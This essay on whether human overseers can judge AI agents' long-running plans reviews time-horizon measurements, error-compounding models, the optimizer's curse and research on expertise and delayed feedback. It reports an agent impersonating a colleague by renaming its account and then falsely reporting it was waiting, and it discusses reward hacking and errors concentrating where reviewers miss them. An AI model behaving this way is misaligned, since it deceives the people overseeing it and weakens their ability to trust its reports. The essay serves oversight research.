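# Can human overseers judge plans that run longer than any they have carried out themselves?

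## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI agents means having people approve, rate, correct or stop the work of software that acts on its own. An agent here is a language model that can use tools to run code, search files or send messages, observe what happens and choose its next action. When an agent's work lasted minutes, the person in charge could usually wait for the result and judge that. Agents now take on work that lasts days and can propose work that would last months, so people increasingly have to decide before there is a result to judge. Few studies have directly tested how reliable such decisions are when the work runs longer than anything the person has carried out. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as forecasting, grant review and laboratory experiments on delayed results.

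Suppose a supervisor at a research laboratory has led twenty projects from proposal to final measurement, each lasting about two weeks. An agent gives her a plan for a three-month programme consisting of three weeks of collecting data, five weeks of training small models, a choice of which model to enlarge, and a final comparison with the current method. The proposal is clear and each part resembles something she has done, but she has never seen how a choice made in week two limits what is possible in week nine. She has to approve, amend or refuse the programme by the end of the day.

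The case is somewhat ahead of current practice. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still "judge which ideas and results to pursue". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. But an agent can write a three-month plan in minutes whether or not it could carry it out, and the supervisor still has to respond to the plan.

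An *overseer* is a person whose approval, rating or veto decides whether an AI's plan goes ahead, or whether the AI earns a reward for it in training. A *plan* is a proposed sequence of actions toward a goal, which the overseer may judge before the work starts or while it goes on. A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of what the AI did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as an alternating series of states, actions and observations, in which the AI acts on a situation, sees what comes back, and repeats this from the new situation until the end.

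The *plan horizon* is the time from a plan's first action to the results by which people should judge it. An overseer's *experience horizon* is the longest plan horizon that she has repeatedly planned for and seen through to its results. A single long project does not count, and neither do multi-year programmes that a manager approves but leaves before they end. The *feedback delay* is the time between a judgment and the evidence that shows whether it was right. In the example, the plan horizon is about thirteen weeks and the experience horizon is two weeks. The feedback delay on today's approval is also thirteen weeks, but if the supervisor reviews the work again at the end of week ten, the delay on that judgment is only three weeks.

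### Before, during and after the work

An overseer can review the same piece of work at three moments, and her task is different at each. Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows the difference. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository.

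A *foresight judgment* is an evaluation made before the results are known. Anyone asked beforehand to approve the plan "ask Alex, copy the repository, start the server" would have approved it, and there was nothing wrong with it. To foresee the failure, a judge would have had to imagine something that wasn't in the plan. An overseer who checked the run at the tenth waiting message would have had an easier time, because the renamed account was already in the log. She could have stopped the run or put it right. She would have had evidence about the part already done, but would still have had to predict the rest. A *hindsight judgment* is an evaluation made once the results are known, when a reader can use the finished record to trace the failure back to its cause.

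An overseer with a complete record of what an agent did may still need foresight to judge it, because hindsight requires knowing the results. If an agent rewrites a shop's prices in an hour and the owner reads the complete trajectory that evening, the owner still has to predict whether customers will stay, which will only become clear over the following months. Even a known result does not settle whether the decision was good, since luck can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed.

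### What makes a judge accurate

Suppose that four judges each give a probability of success to the same ten plans, of which four later succeed and six fail.

| Judge | Probabilities given | Success–failure pairs ranked correctly | Plans approved at a cutoff of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% to all ten | 50% (every pair is a tie) | None |
| B | 90% to the four that succeed, 70% to the six that fail | 100% | Ten, of which four succeed |
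| C and D (identical) | 80% to five plans, of which one succeeds; 20% to five, of which three succeed | 29% | Five, of which one succeeds |

*Discrimination* is how well a judge's scores separate the plans that succeed from the plans that fail. One way to measure it is to pair every success with every failure, which gives 24 pairs here, and take the percentage of pairs in which the success has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 50%. Judge B ranks every pair correctly, and Judge A cannot tell any two plans apart.

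*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which things happen. A is perfectly calibrated, having given every plan 40% when 40% of them succeeded. B is badly overconfident, because the plans to which B gave 70% all failed. B would still do well at choosing one plan out of ten, since that takes only discrimination. Deciding whether a single expensive plan should go ahead takes calibration too, and B would approve all ten despite ranking them flawlessly.

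Judges C and D agree on every plan, and they do worse than a coin flip. Averaging their scores changes nothing because they make the same mistakes. This is *correlated error*, meaning mistakes shared by several judges, or by several parts of one evaluation, that averaging does not remove. A whole profession can share a mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light was thought to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and a poll in 1880 would have shown excellent agreement. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

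This difference matters in practice for long plans. Agreement can be computed the same afternoon the plans are scored, but discrimination and calibration can't be computed until the plans have run. With a plan horizon of three months, collecting the ten outcomes in the table takes at least that long. Agreement is therefore the simplest figure to report, and readers can easily mistake it for accuracy.

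### Approval, and the assumption beneath it

People use approval of an AI's work in two ways. In supervision, the agent proposes an action and takes it only if the overseer approves. In training, approval supplies the reward. People rate or compare a model's outputs, developers often train a second model to predict those ratings, and an algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. Such training rewards whatever people approve of, whether or not it works. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the pressure to win approval concentrates an agent's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The extreme case is *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores highly in training through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it.

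Both uses usually rest on the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. If that is so, a person can supervise an agent more capable than herself. The assumption is well founded for mathematical proofs. Finding a proof may take years, but a reader or a proof-checking program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, and no line depends on future events. Software that comes with a good set of tests is similar, since anyone can run them. Bowkis and colleagues call such work crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Even so, a check on software is only as good as the tests. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that a substantial share of the claimed successes on SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, came from weak tests or leaked training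 data.

It is more doubtful that a supervisor can judge a strategy whose results arrive months later. To know whether the three-month programme will work, she has to estimate what the data will look like in week three, what the agent will do about it, and whether the choice of model in week eight will still make sense by then. That takes most of the knowledge needed to write a good programme. A justified veto may well be easier than good planning, because she needs to find only one fatal flaw, whereas the plan's author has to avoid them all. A justified approval, however, rests on her having found no flaw, which is weak evidence when the most likely flaws are of a kind she has never encountered.

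Bowkis and colleagues put judgments of this sort at the other end of their scale, among fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment of it is systematically flawed. They point out that science has generally progressed despite many such flawed judgments, because researchers tried things, saw them fail and revised. This process works best where tests are easy. It is slower for long plans, because each round of trying and failing takes as long as the plan.

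AI developers face the same divide when they train models. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It works less readily where nobody can define success precisely or where confirmation takes a long time, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. That result counts against the models' research judgment, but it is itself an expert opinion of a proposal, the same kind of evidence as the supervisor's yes or no.

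The assumption is thus safest for judgments made in hindsight. Once the three months are over, the supervisor may see at a glance that the programme failed. The question is whether the supervisor could have predicted that failure on the first day.

### Steps, hours and human-equivalent time

"Long" has several meanings in this literature. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. Wang and colleagues distinguish that number from the number an agent actually takes, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Length can also be measured in wall-clock time, which can diverge widely from the number of steps. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two of them changed anything outside the agent.

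A third measure is the time that a skilled person would need for the same task. The best-known version is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length t of each task. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the original curve is

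log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success, α reflects its ability, and β is the rate at which its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). For GPT-4, a model of 2023, the estimate is about four minutes.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

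METR last added a model to this series, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026, and warned then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Sixteen hours, or two working days, is therefore the longest horizon the series can support, and the evidence is thin near that limit. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions, according to METR's March note on its modelling (METR, 2026). Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time, according to its January announcement of the suite (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found the growth rate more robust than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error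 as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

These tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the limits of newer models. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

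Figures from inside companies are much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% reliability. Extrapolating METR's trend to September gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about twelve minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed from a separate index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may be extrapolation error. Part must also come from the tasks, because METR's are self-contained and scored by a program, while everyday research depends on context and often has no automatic score.

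The plan horizon differs from all of these measures. A METR task ends when a program scores it, so its results arrive with the last action. The supervisor's programme ends when the final comparison is in, however fast the agent works. An agent can write code faster, but it can do little to shorten a training run that takes a fixed number of weeks, and nothing to shorten the season it takes for customers to leave.

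Elapsed time can also understate the length of a plan when the agent works fast. If an agent did three months of human labour in ten days, and the results also arrived within those ten days, the plan horizon would fall within the supervisor's two weeks of experience, but the run would contain far more interdependent decisions than any project she has followed. A supervisor may struggle to judge a plan because the results come late, because the chain of decisions is long, or both, and a study that varies only one of these gives little information about the other.

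## How a judge's error should grow with a plan's length

In simple mathematical models, a small misjudgment about each part of a plan can become a large one about the whole. The most basic model treats a plan as n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

Suppose the supervisor believes each step of the agent's plan is 99% reliable when the true figure is 97%. Her error on a single step is two percentage points, which few people would notice.

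| Steps | Her estimate | True chance of success | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 1.02 |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 60 | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 59 |

The gap between her estimate and the true chance of success peaks at about 39 percentage points when the plan has 54 steps, then shrinks as both approach zero. The ratio between them keeps growing. Whether the gap or the ratio matters depends on the decision. If she approves any plan that she thinks is more likely to succeed than to fail, she will approve plans of up to 68 steps, although plans of 23 steps or more are actually more likely to fail. She would correctly refuse a 200-step plan under that rule. But if success were worth twenty times the plan's cost, the plan would be worth funding at any chance of success above 5%. Her estimate of 13% would then lead her to approve the 200-step plan,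 although its true chance is 0.2%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length H at which an agent's chance of success falls to s, giving H = ln(s) / ln(p). An agent has an even chance of finishing about 23 steps if each is 97% reliable, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that reliability is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects a mistake, so a single error makes the task fail.

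Under those assumptions, experience with short plans would be enough to judge long ones. If the supervisor's twenty past projects had twenty steps each, she would have seen about eleven succeed if each step was 97% reliable and about sixteen if each was 99% reliable, and could usually have told the two apart. She could then use the formula to estimate a longer plan's chance of success. The formula breaks down if the long plan contains new kinds of step, or if a choice in week two changes the odds in week nine.

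The table's figures also depend on her overrating every step equally. Because the steps' probabilities multiply, their logarithms add. If her errors are all in the same direction, the error in the logarithm of her estimate grows in proportion to n, and overrating each of 100 steps by about 2% inflates the estimate 7.7 times. If the errors are independent and as often too low as too high, they partly cancel, and the total error in the logarithm typically grows only with the square root of n. Errors of about 2% over 100 steps then typically shift her estimate by a factor of 1.2, up or down. General optimism about the agent therefore distorts her estimate far more than independent errors of the same size on individual steps.

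### Risks that build up over time

The same arithmetic applies to a danger that is present throughout a plan. If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. It would be wrong to add the yearly figures, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%.

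In the supervisor's case, a 2% weekly chance of a fatal setback comes to 4% over a two-week project and 23% over thirteen weeks. Adding the weekly chances would give her 26%, which is close enough for a plan of this length, but averaging them would leave her at 2%. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up, but Tetlock and colleagues point out that someone who starts with too high a figure for the first period and then barely raises it for longer ones may end up near the truth.

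The formula assumes that f stays the same, that the periods are independent, and that the judge knows f. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it still averages 1%, but the risk over a century is 47%, the average of 9.5% and 85%. A judge who is unsure of f should therefore expect long-run risk to rise more slowly than the formula suggests.

### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

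Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this kind of model to METR's tests. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person would need. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

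The model predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close given the noise. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so the model predicts 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. They may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

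Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a 6% chance of success, while k = 0.6 gives 20%. But k = 0.6 gives a lower estimate for very reliable work, because the length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time drops from about a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and makes that 99% length about twenty times as long, so Ord regards such figures as deeply uncertain.

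*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that neither curve can show whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easier, with a half-life of eight. The agent would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the first figure with a single constant hazard would give only 6% at eight hours. Success declines more slowly than that only because the tasks differ in difficulty, and almost all the successes at eight hours are on the easier ones.

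Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the explanations. With a constant hazard, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls during a task, the two short successes are less likely than the long one, and if it rises, they are more likely. Zhao found no model in METR's public data whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. Results from the newer release were mixed, and the rise was no longer clear for any of its strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

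This method assumes that a short task behaves like the opening stretch of a longer one, which METR's data cannot confirm because no task appears at two lengths. An apparently rising hazard could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely changes between tasks of two and thirty minutes, but elsewhere rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to thirty therefore adds much less difficulty than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

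So the supervisor cannot calculate an agent's chances on a three-month programme from its record on one-day tasks. Even if researchers settled the shape of the curve, the supervisor would have to extrapolate far beyond METR's longest task, because three months of full-time work is about 17 times as long.

### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

Step-by-step tests of agents contradict both assumptions behind pⁿ. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more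 mistakes later, except for those that reason before answering.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how mistakes cluster in more realistic work, using step-by-step labels on finished runs. The runs averaged 28 steps in software engineering tasks and 33 in computer-use tasks. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

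When mistakes cluster, more runs are free of them than the average error rate alone would suggest. At the software rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. A judge who knew only that average and treated steps as independent would expect 25% of 28-step runs to contain no mistakes. The measured rates imply 43%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs, which contain more mistakes on average.

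Agents also recover from some mistakes. Software agents that made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test can expose a software mistake that the agent overlooked. Adding 72% of the flawed runs to the 43% without mistakes gives an overall success rate of about 84%, nearly twice what the model without recovery predicts. This is only a rough illustration, since many of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

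Feedback helps only if something acts on it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and a sample of only failures cannot show how often agents recover from errors. The findings still suggest that an overseer should not count on an agent to notice contrary evidence in the record.

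Software tests return a result in seconds or minutes. In the three-month programme, the consequences of a bad choice in week two may not appear until week nine, when seven weeks of work depend on it. If recovery depends on quick feedback, long plans may fit the pessimistic formula better than software tasks do.

### Deviations that shrink, persist or grow

Plans can also drift gradually from their expected course. A one-line model covers the main possibilities. Let x(t) be the distance from the expected course at the end of week t. Each week a proportion a of the existing deviation carries over, and a random shock with a standard deviation of 1 is added:

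x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + shock

| Proportion carried over each week | Typical deviation after 2 weeks | Typical deviation after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half of it corrected) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 (shocks accumulate) | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 (deviations double) | 2.2 | 4,730 |

In the first row, regular correction stops the growth almost at once. In the second, the variances of the shocks add, so the spread grows with the square root of time. In the third, it grows exponentially, as small errors do in chaotic systems. The usual example is weather, where tiny errors in the starting data become large within weeks. Better information is of limited use here. If deviations double every week, halving the initial error extends useful prediction by one week. Real deviations stop growing once they are as large as the range of possible results, and by then a forecast is no better than predicting the average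 outcome.

After two weeks the three cases differ by at most a factor of two, which ordinary variation between projects could easily hide. After thirteen weeks they differ by a factor of thousands. A supervisor with twenty successful two-week projects may have no idea which row describes her field. Unlike in the model of independent steps, the result of the long plan depends on a quantity she can barely estimate from her short projects.

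### Choosing the plan with the highest score

An agent can write a hundred plans, and the supervisor may then approve the one she rates highest. This favours good plans, but also plans she has overrated. The chosen plan's score is therefore too high on average, even if her scores across all plans are accurate on average. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

The size of the effect is easy to derive when plans' true values and the supervisor's errors are normally distributed. Let a plan's true value V have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The supervisor's score is S = V + E, where E is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Variances add, so the scores have standard deviation √(1 + σ²). Real differences between plans account for 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in scores. The expected true value of a plan with score S is therefore S/(1 + σ²).

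The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The top score therefore averages 2.51 × √(1 + σ²), and the winner's true value averages 2.51/√(1 + σ²).

| Noise in the scores (σ) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

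A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average, so even the noisiest judge here is better than none. But as the noise rises from 1 to 3, the winner's score more than doubles while its true value falls by more than half. If a plan had to be worth at least 1 to break even, the winner in the last row would on average be a loss, despite a score of nearly 8. If the supervisor's errors about successive stages were independent, a plan nine times as long would have three times the noise. Accidents that happen after the choice make the results vary more, but they do not make the winning score too high.

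She could correct for the curse by multiplying each score by 1/(1 + σ²). To do that she has to know σ, which she can learn only by comparing past scores with results.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies a similar model to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. After the first rewrite, between 4% and 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. When most proposals are harmful, a positive measured gain is not enough to justify accepting one. If the proposals' true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, and independent measurement noise has standard deviation e, the system should accept a proposal only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². With μ = −0.5 and s = 1, this threshold is 0.5 when e is 1 and 4.5 when e is 3. An overseer whose judgments get noisier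 with length should therefore require a much higher estimated gain before approving a long plan.

In a preregistered experiment, when these systems used 16 questions to choose between versions, their final scores exceeded their accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang could reduce the noise by adding questions, but there is no comparably easy way to reduce it for a plan that takes three months to show results.

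### Training against the judge

Picking a plan from a list applies fairly mild selection pressure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) sets out the standard result that the expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which is 3.0 for 100 plans and only 4.3 for 10,000. The derivation above also assumes that each plan's error is drawn independently at random.

Training an AI on the judge's scores repeats the selection over many rounds, each building on the outputs that scored well before. A judge with a lasting blind spot rewards the same kind of output every time, so the AI can learn to produce what the judge overrates, including outputs it would almost never have produced by chance.

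*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model produces three kinds of answer with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The scoring system looks informative on ordinary answers because it correctly ranks the first kind above the second, but it gives its highest score to the rare third kind. A random answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. Picking the best-scoring of five answers raises this to 0.84, because the third kind is rarely among them. Picking from 100 lowers it to 0.47, because 87% of sets of 100 contain at least one answer of the third kind. Training directly raises the probability of the third kind, and with enough training the model produces almost nothing else, leaving acceptability at 0.4.

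With normally distributed errors, a longer list always raises the winner's expected true value, however noisy the judge. A decline requires errors that are large and tied to particular outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates two such cases. When the score overrated rare, poor outputs, the true reward rose from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67 under training and 0.68 under selection from longer and longer lists. It then fell to 0.40 under the strongest training in the calculation, and towards 0.10 as the lists grew to 4,096 outputs. When the score overrated an output that was already common, both methods lowered the true reward from the start. Selection can therefore do as much harm as training if the list is long enough, but a person is unlikely to read thousands of proposals.

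*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which further optimization lowers the true reward. Developers need some measure of the true reward to find this point, and for long plans they get that measure months after the scores.

### The size of the error

Every calculation here starts with an assumed error in the judge. If the supervisor had believed in 97.5% reliability instead of 99%, she would have given the 60-step plan a 22% chance, close to the true 16%. If she had believed in 95%, she would have given it 5%, which is too low. She might also not reason in steps, but compare the programme with others she has heard of, and her error could then follow a different rule. Finding out which of these people do, and how noisy their scores become as plans get longer, requires records of what people predicted and what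 then happened, which the formulas cannot replace.

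## Experiments on delayed results and multi-step risk

People correct their judgment by seeing how things turn out, so an overseer's error should depend on how many plans she has followed to completion and how soon she learned the results. Psychologists from two traditions have studied this question, and they long disagreed about experts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, a leading figure in each tradition, compared their views for several years and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed about when to trust a professional's intuition.

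### When experience produces sound judgment

Klein's tradition, known as naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues asked how commanders of fire crews make good decisions without time to compare options. The researchers expected each commander to weigh two possibilities, but most considered only one. The commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If the imagined action went wrong, the commander changed it or moved on to the next most plausible one. Researchers have since found the same pattern among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations.

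Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, compares people's judgments with results or with statistical rules. It goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies of predictions of outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. Simple statistical formulas beat the human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every study. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. He stayed sure even after the training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

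The two men agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for signs visible now to predict what happens later, and the person must have been able to learn those signs through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some detect dangerous infections before blood tests do. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because the price already reflects any sign the public can see. Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. It depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so a fluent plan can inspire confidence even if it would fail.

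Much like the fire commander, an overseer reading an agent's proposal has a single option to imagine carrying out. The supervisor can judge the first two weeks of the three-month programme by drawing on twenty projects that she has watched to the end, but she has no comparable experience for week nine. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it the normal case. Financial and intelligence analysts, for example, may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at short-term judgments can then make them overconfident about long-term ones.

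Quick feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. An overseer has a milder version of this problem. She sees how the plans she approves turn out, but the plans she refuses never run, so she doesn't learn whether she was right to refuse them.

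Some experts know where their skill ends. Klein pointed to weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who tend to resist judging matters outside their competence. A supervisor with that habit would ask for help with a three-month plan. Kahneman had in mind psychotherapists and finance professionals, who often do not notice when they have gone beyond their competence. It is hard to say which group a research supervisor resembles, because her short experiments give clear results but her profession's long programmes often do not.

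Naturalistic studies also provide weaker measurements of expertise. Researchers usually identify experts by asking the people who work with them, and Güss, a psychologist, cites a 2005 assessment that the field still lacked generally accepted criteria of rigour. The studies also mainly describe skill at acting within minutes. Cohen-Hatton and Honey note that commanders at emergencies often go from gathering information to acting without forming an explicit plan, and they tested training that prompts commanders to consider goals, consequences and risks first. An overseer assessing a written plan uses a different skill from the one these studies mainly describe.

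### How many plans a person can see through

The second condition, enough practice with feedback, becomes hard to meet as plans get longer. The table assumes 250 working days a year and plans that run one after another.

| Time from action to result | Plans completed in ten years | Times a warning sign found in one plan in ten would appear |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,500 | 250 |
| Three months | 40 | 4 |
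| Two years | 5 | 0.5 |

According to *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), reaching the highest levels of skill typically takes thousands of hours of practice, often about 10,000. Ten years of full-time work provides about 20,000 hours in every row of the table, but a manager of two-year projects sees only five results in that time. Five successes would be weak evidence of skill, since one in 32 people whose projects succeed half the time would have the same record.

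The table is too pessimistic in some respects. A manager who ran ten three-month projects at once would see 400 results in ten years, although she could apply the lessons of one batch to the next only 40 times, and projects in the same quarter are affected by the same chance events. Long projects also produce evidence before they end. The supervisor will know in week three whether the data are usable, but will not learn until week nine whether the choice in week two was a mistake.

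More hours of familiar work do not make up for the missing experience either. Larrick and Feiler report that expertise transfers little from one domain to another, and that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them. Thousands of hours of city driving do not prepare anyone for professional racing. By the same reasoning, another hundred two-week projects would make the supervisor quicker and surer at them, but she might learn very little about what happens in week nine.

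### Acting now and seeing the result later

Experimenters can compress months into minutes and choose how long results are delayed. The best-known example is the beer game, a board game developed at MIT to teach management students. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each keep a stock of beer, and each except the factory orders from the next in line. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar. Players place an order every week, and the beer arrives three or four weeks later, or longer if the supplier has run out. Explaining the game and playing about 36 weeks takes 90 minutes, so four weeks of play last at most ten minutes.

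Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included MIT students and senior executives of a computer company. Customers ordered four cases a week at first and eight from week five on. This single change produced large swings in every game. The factories' production orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, and stocks fell far below zero before overshooting.

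The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a benchmark computer simulation in which all four positions followed a simple ordering rule with the best settings and no more information than the players had. The ratio includes costs that teammates caused one another, so it does not measure one person's error. It is unlikely to overstate the teams' losses, because the 37 other games that Sterman discarded for bookkeeping mistakes tended to have slightly higher costs.

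Sterman then fitted a rule to each player's orders, which in simplified form is

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts all of it. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. Sterman compares this undercounting to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived and the diner is still hungry.

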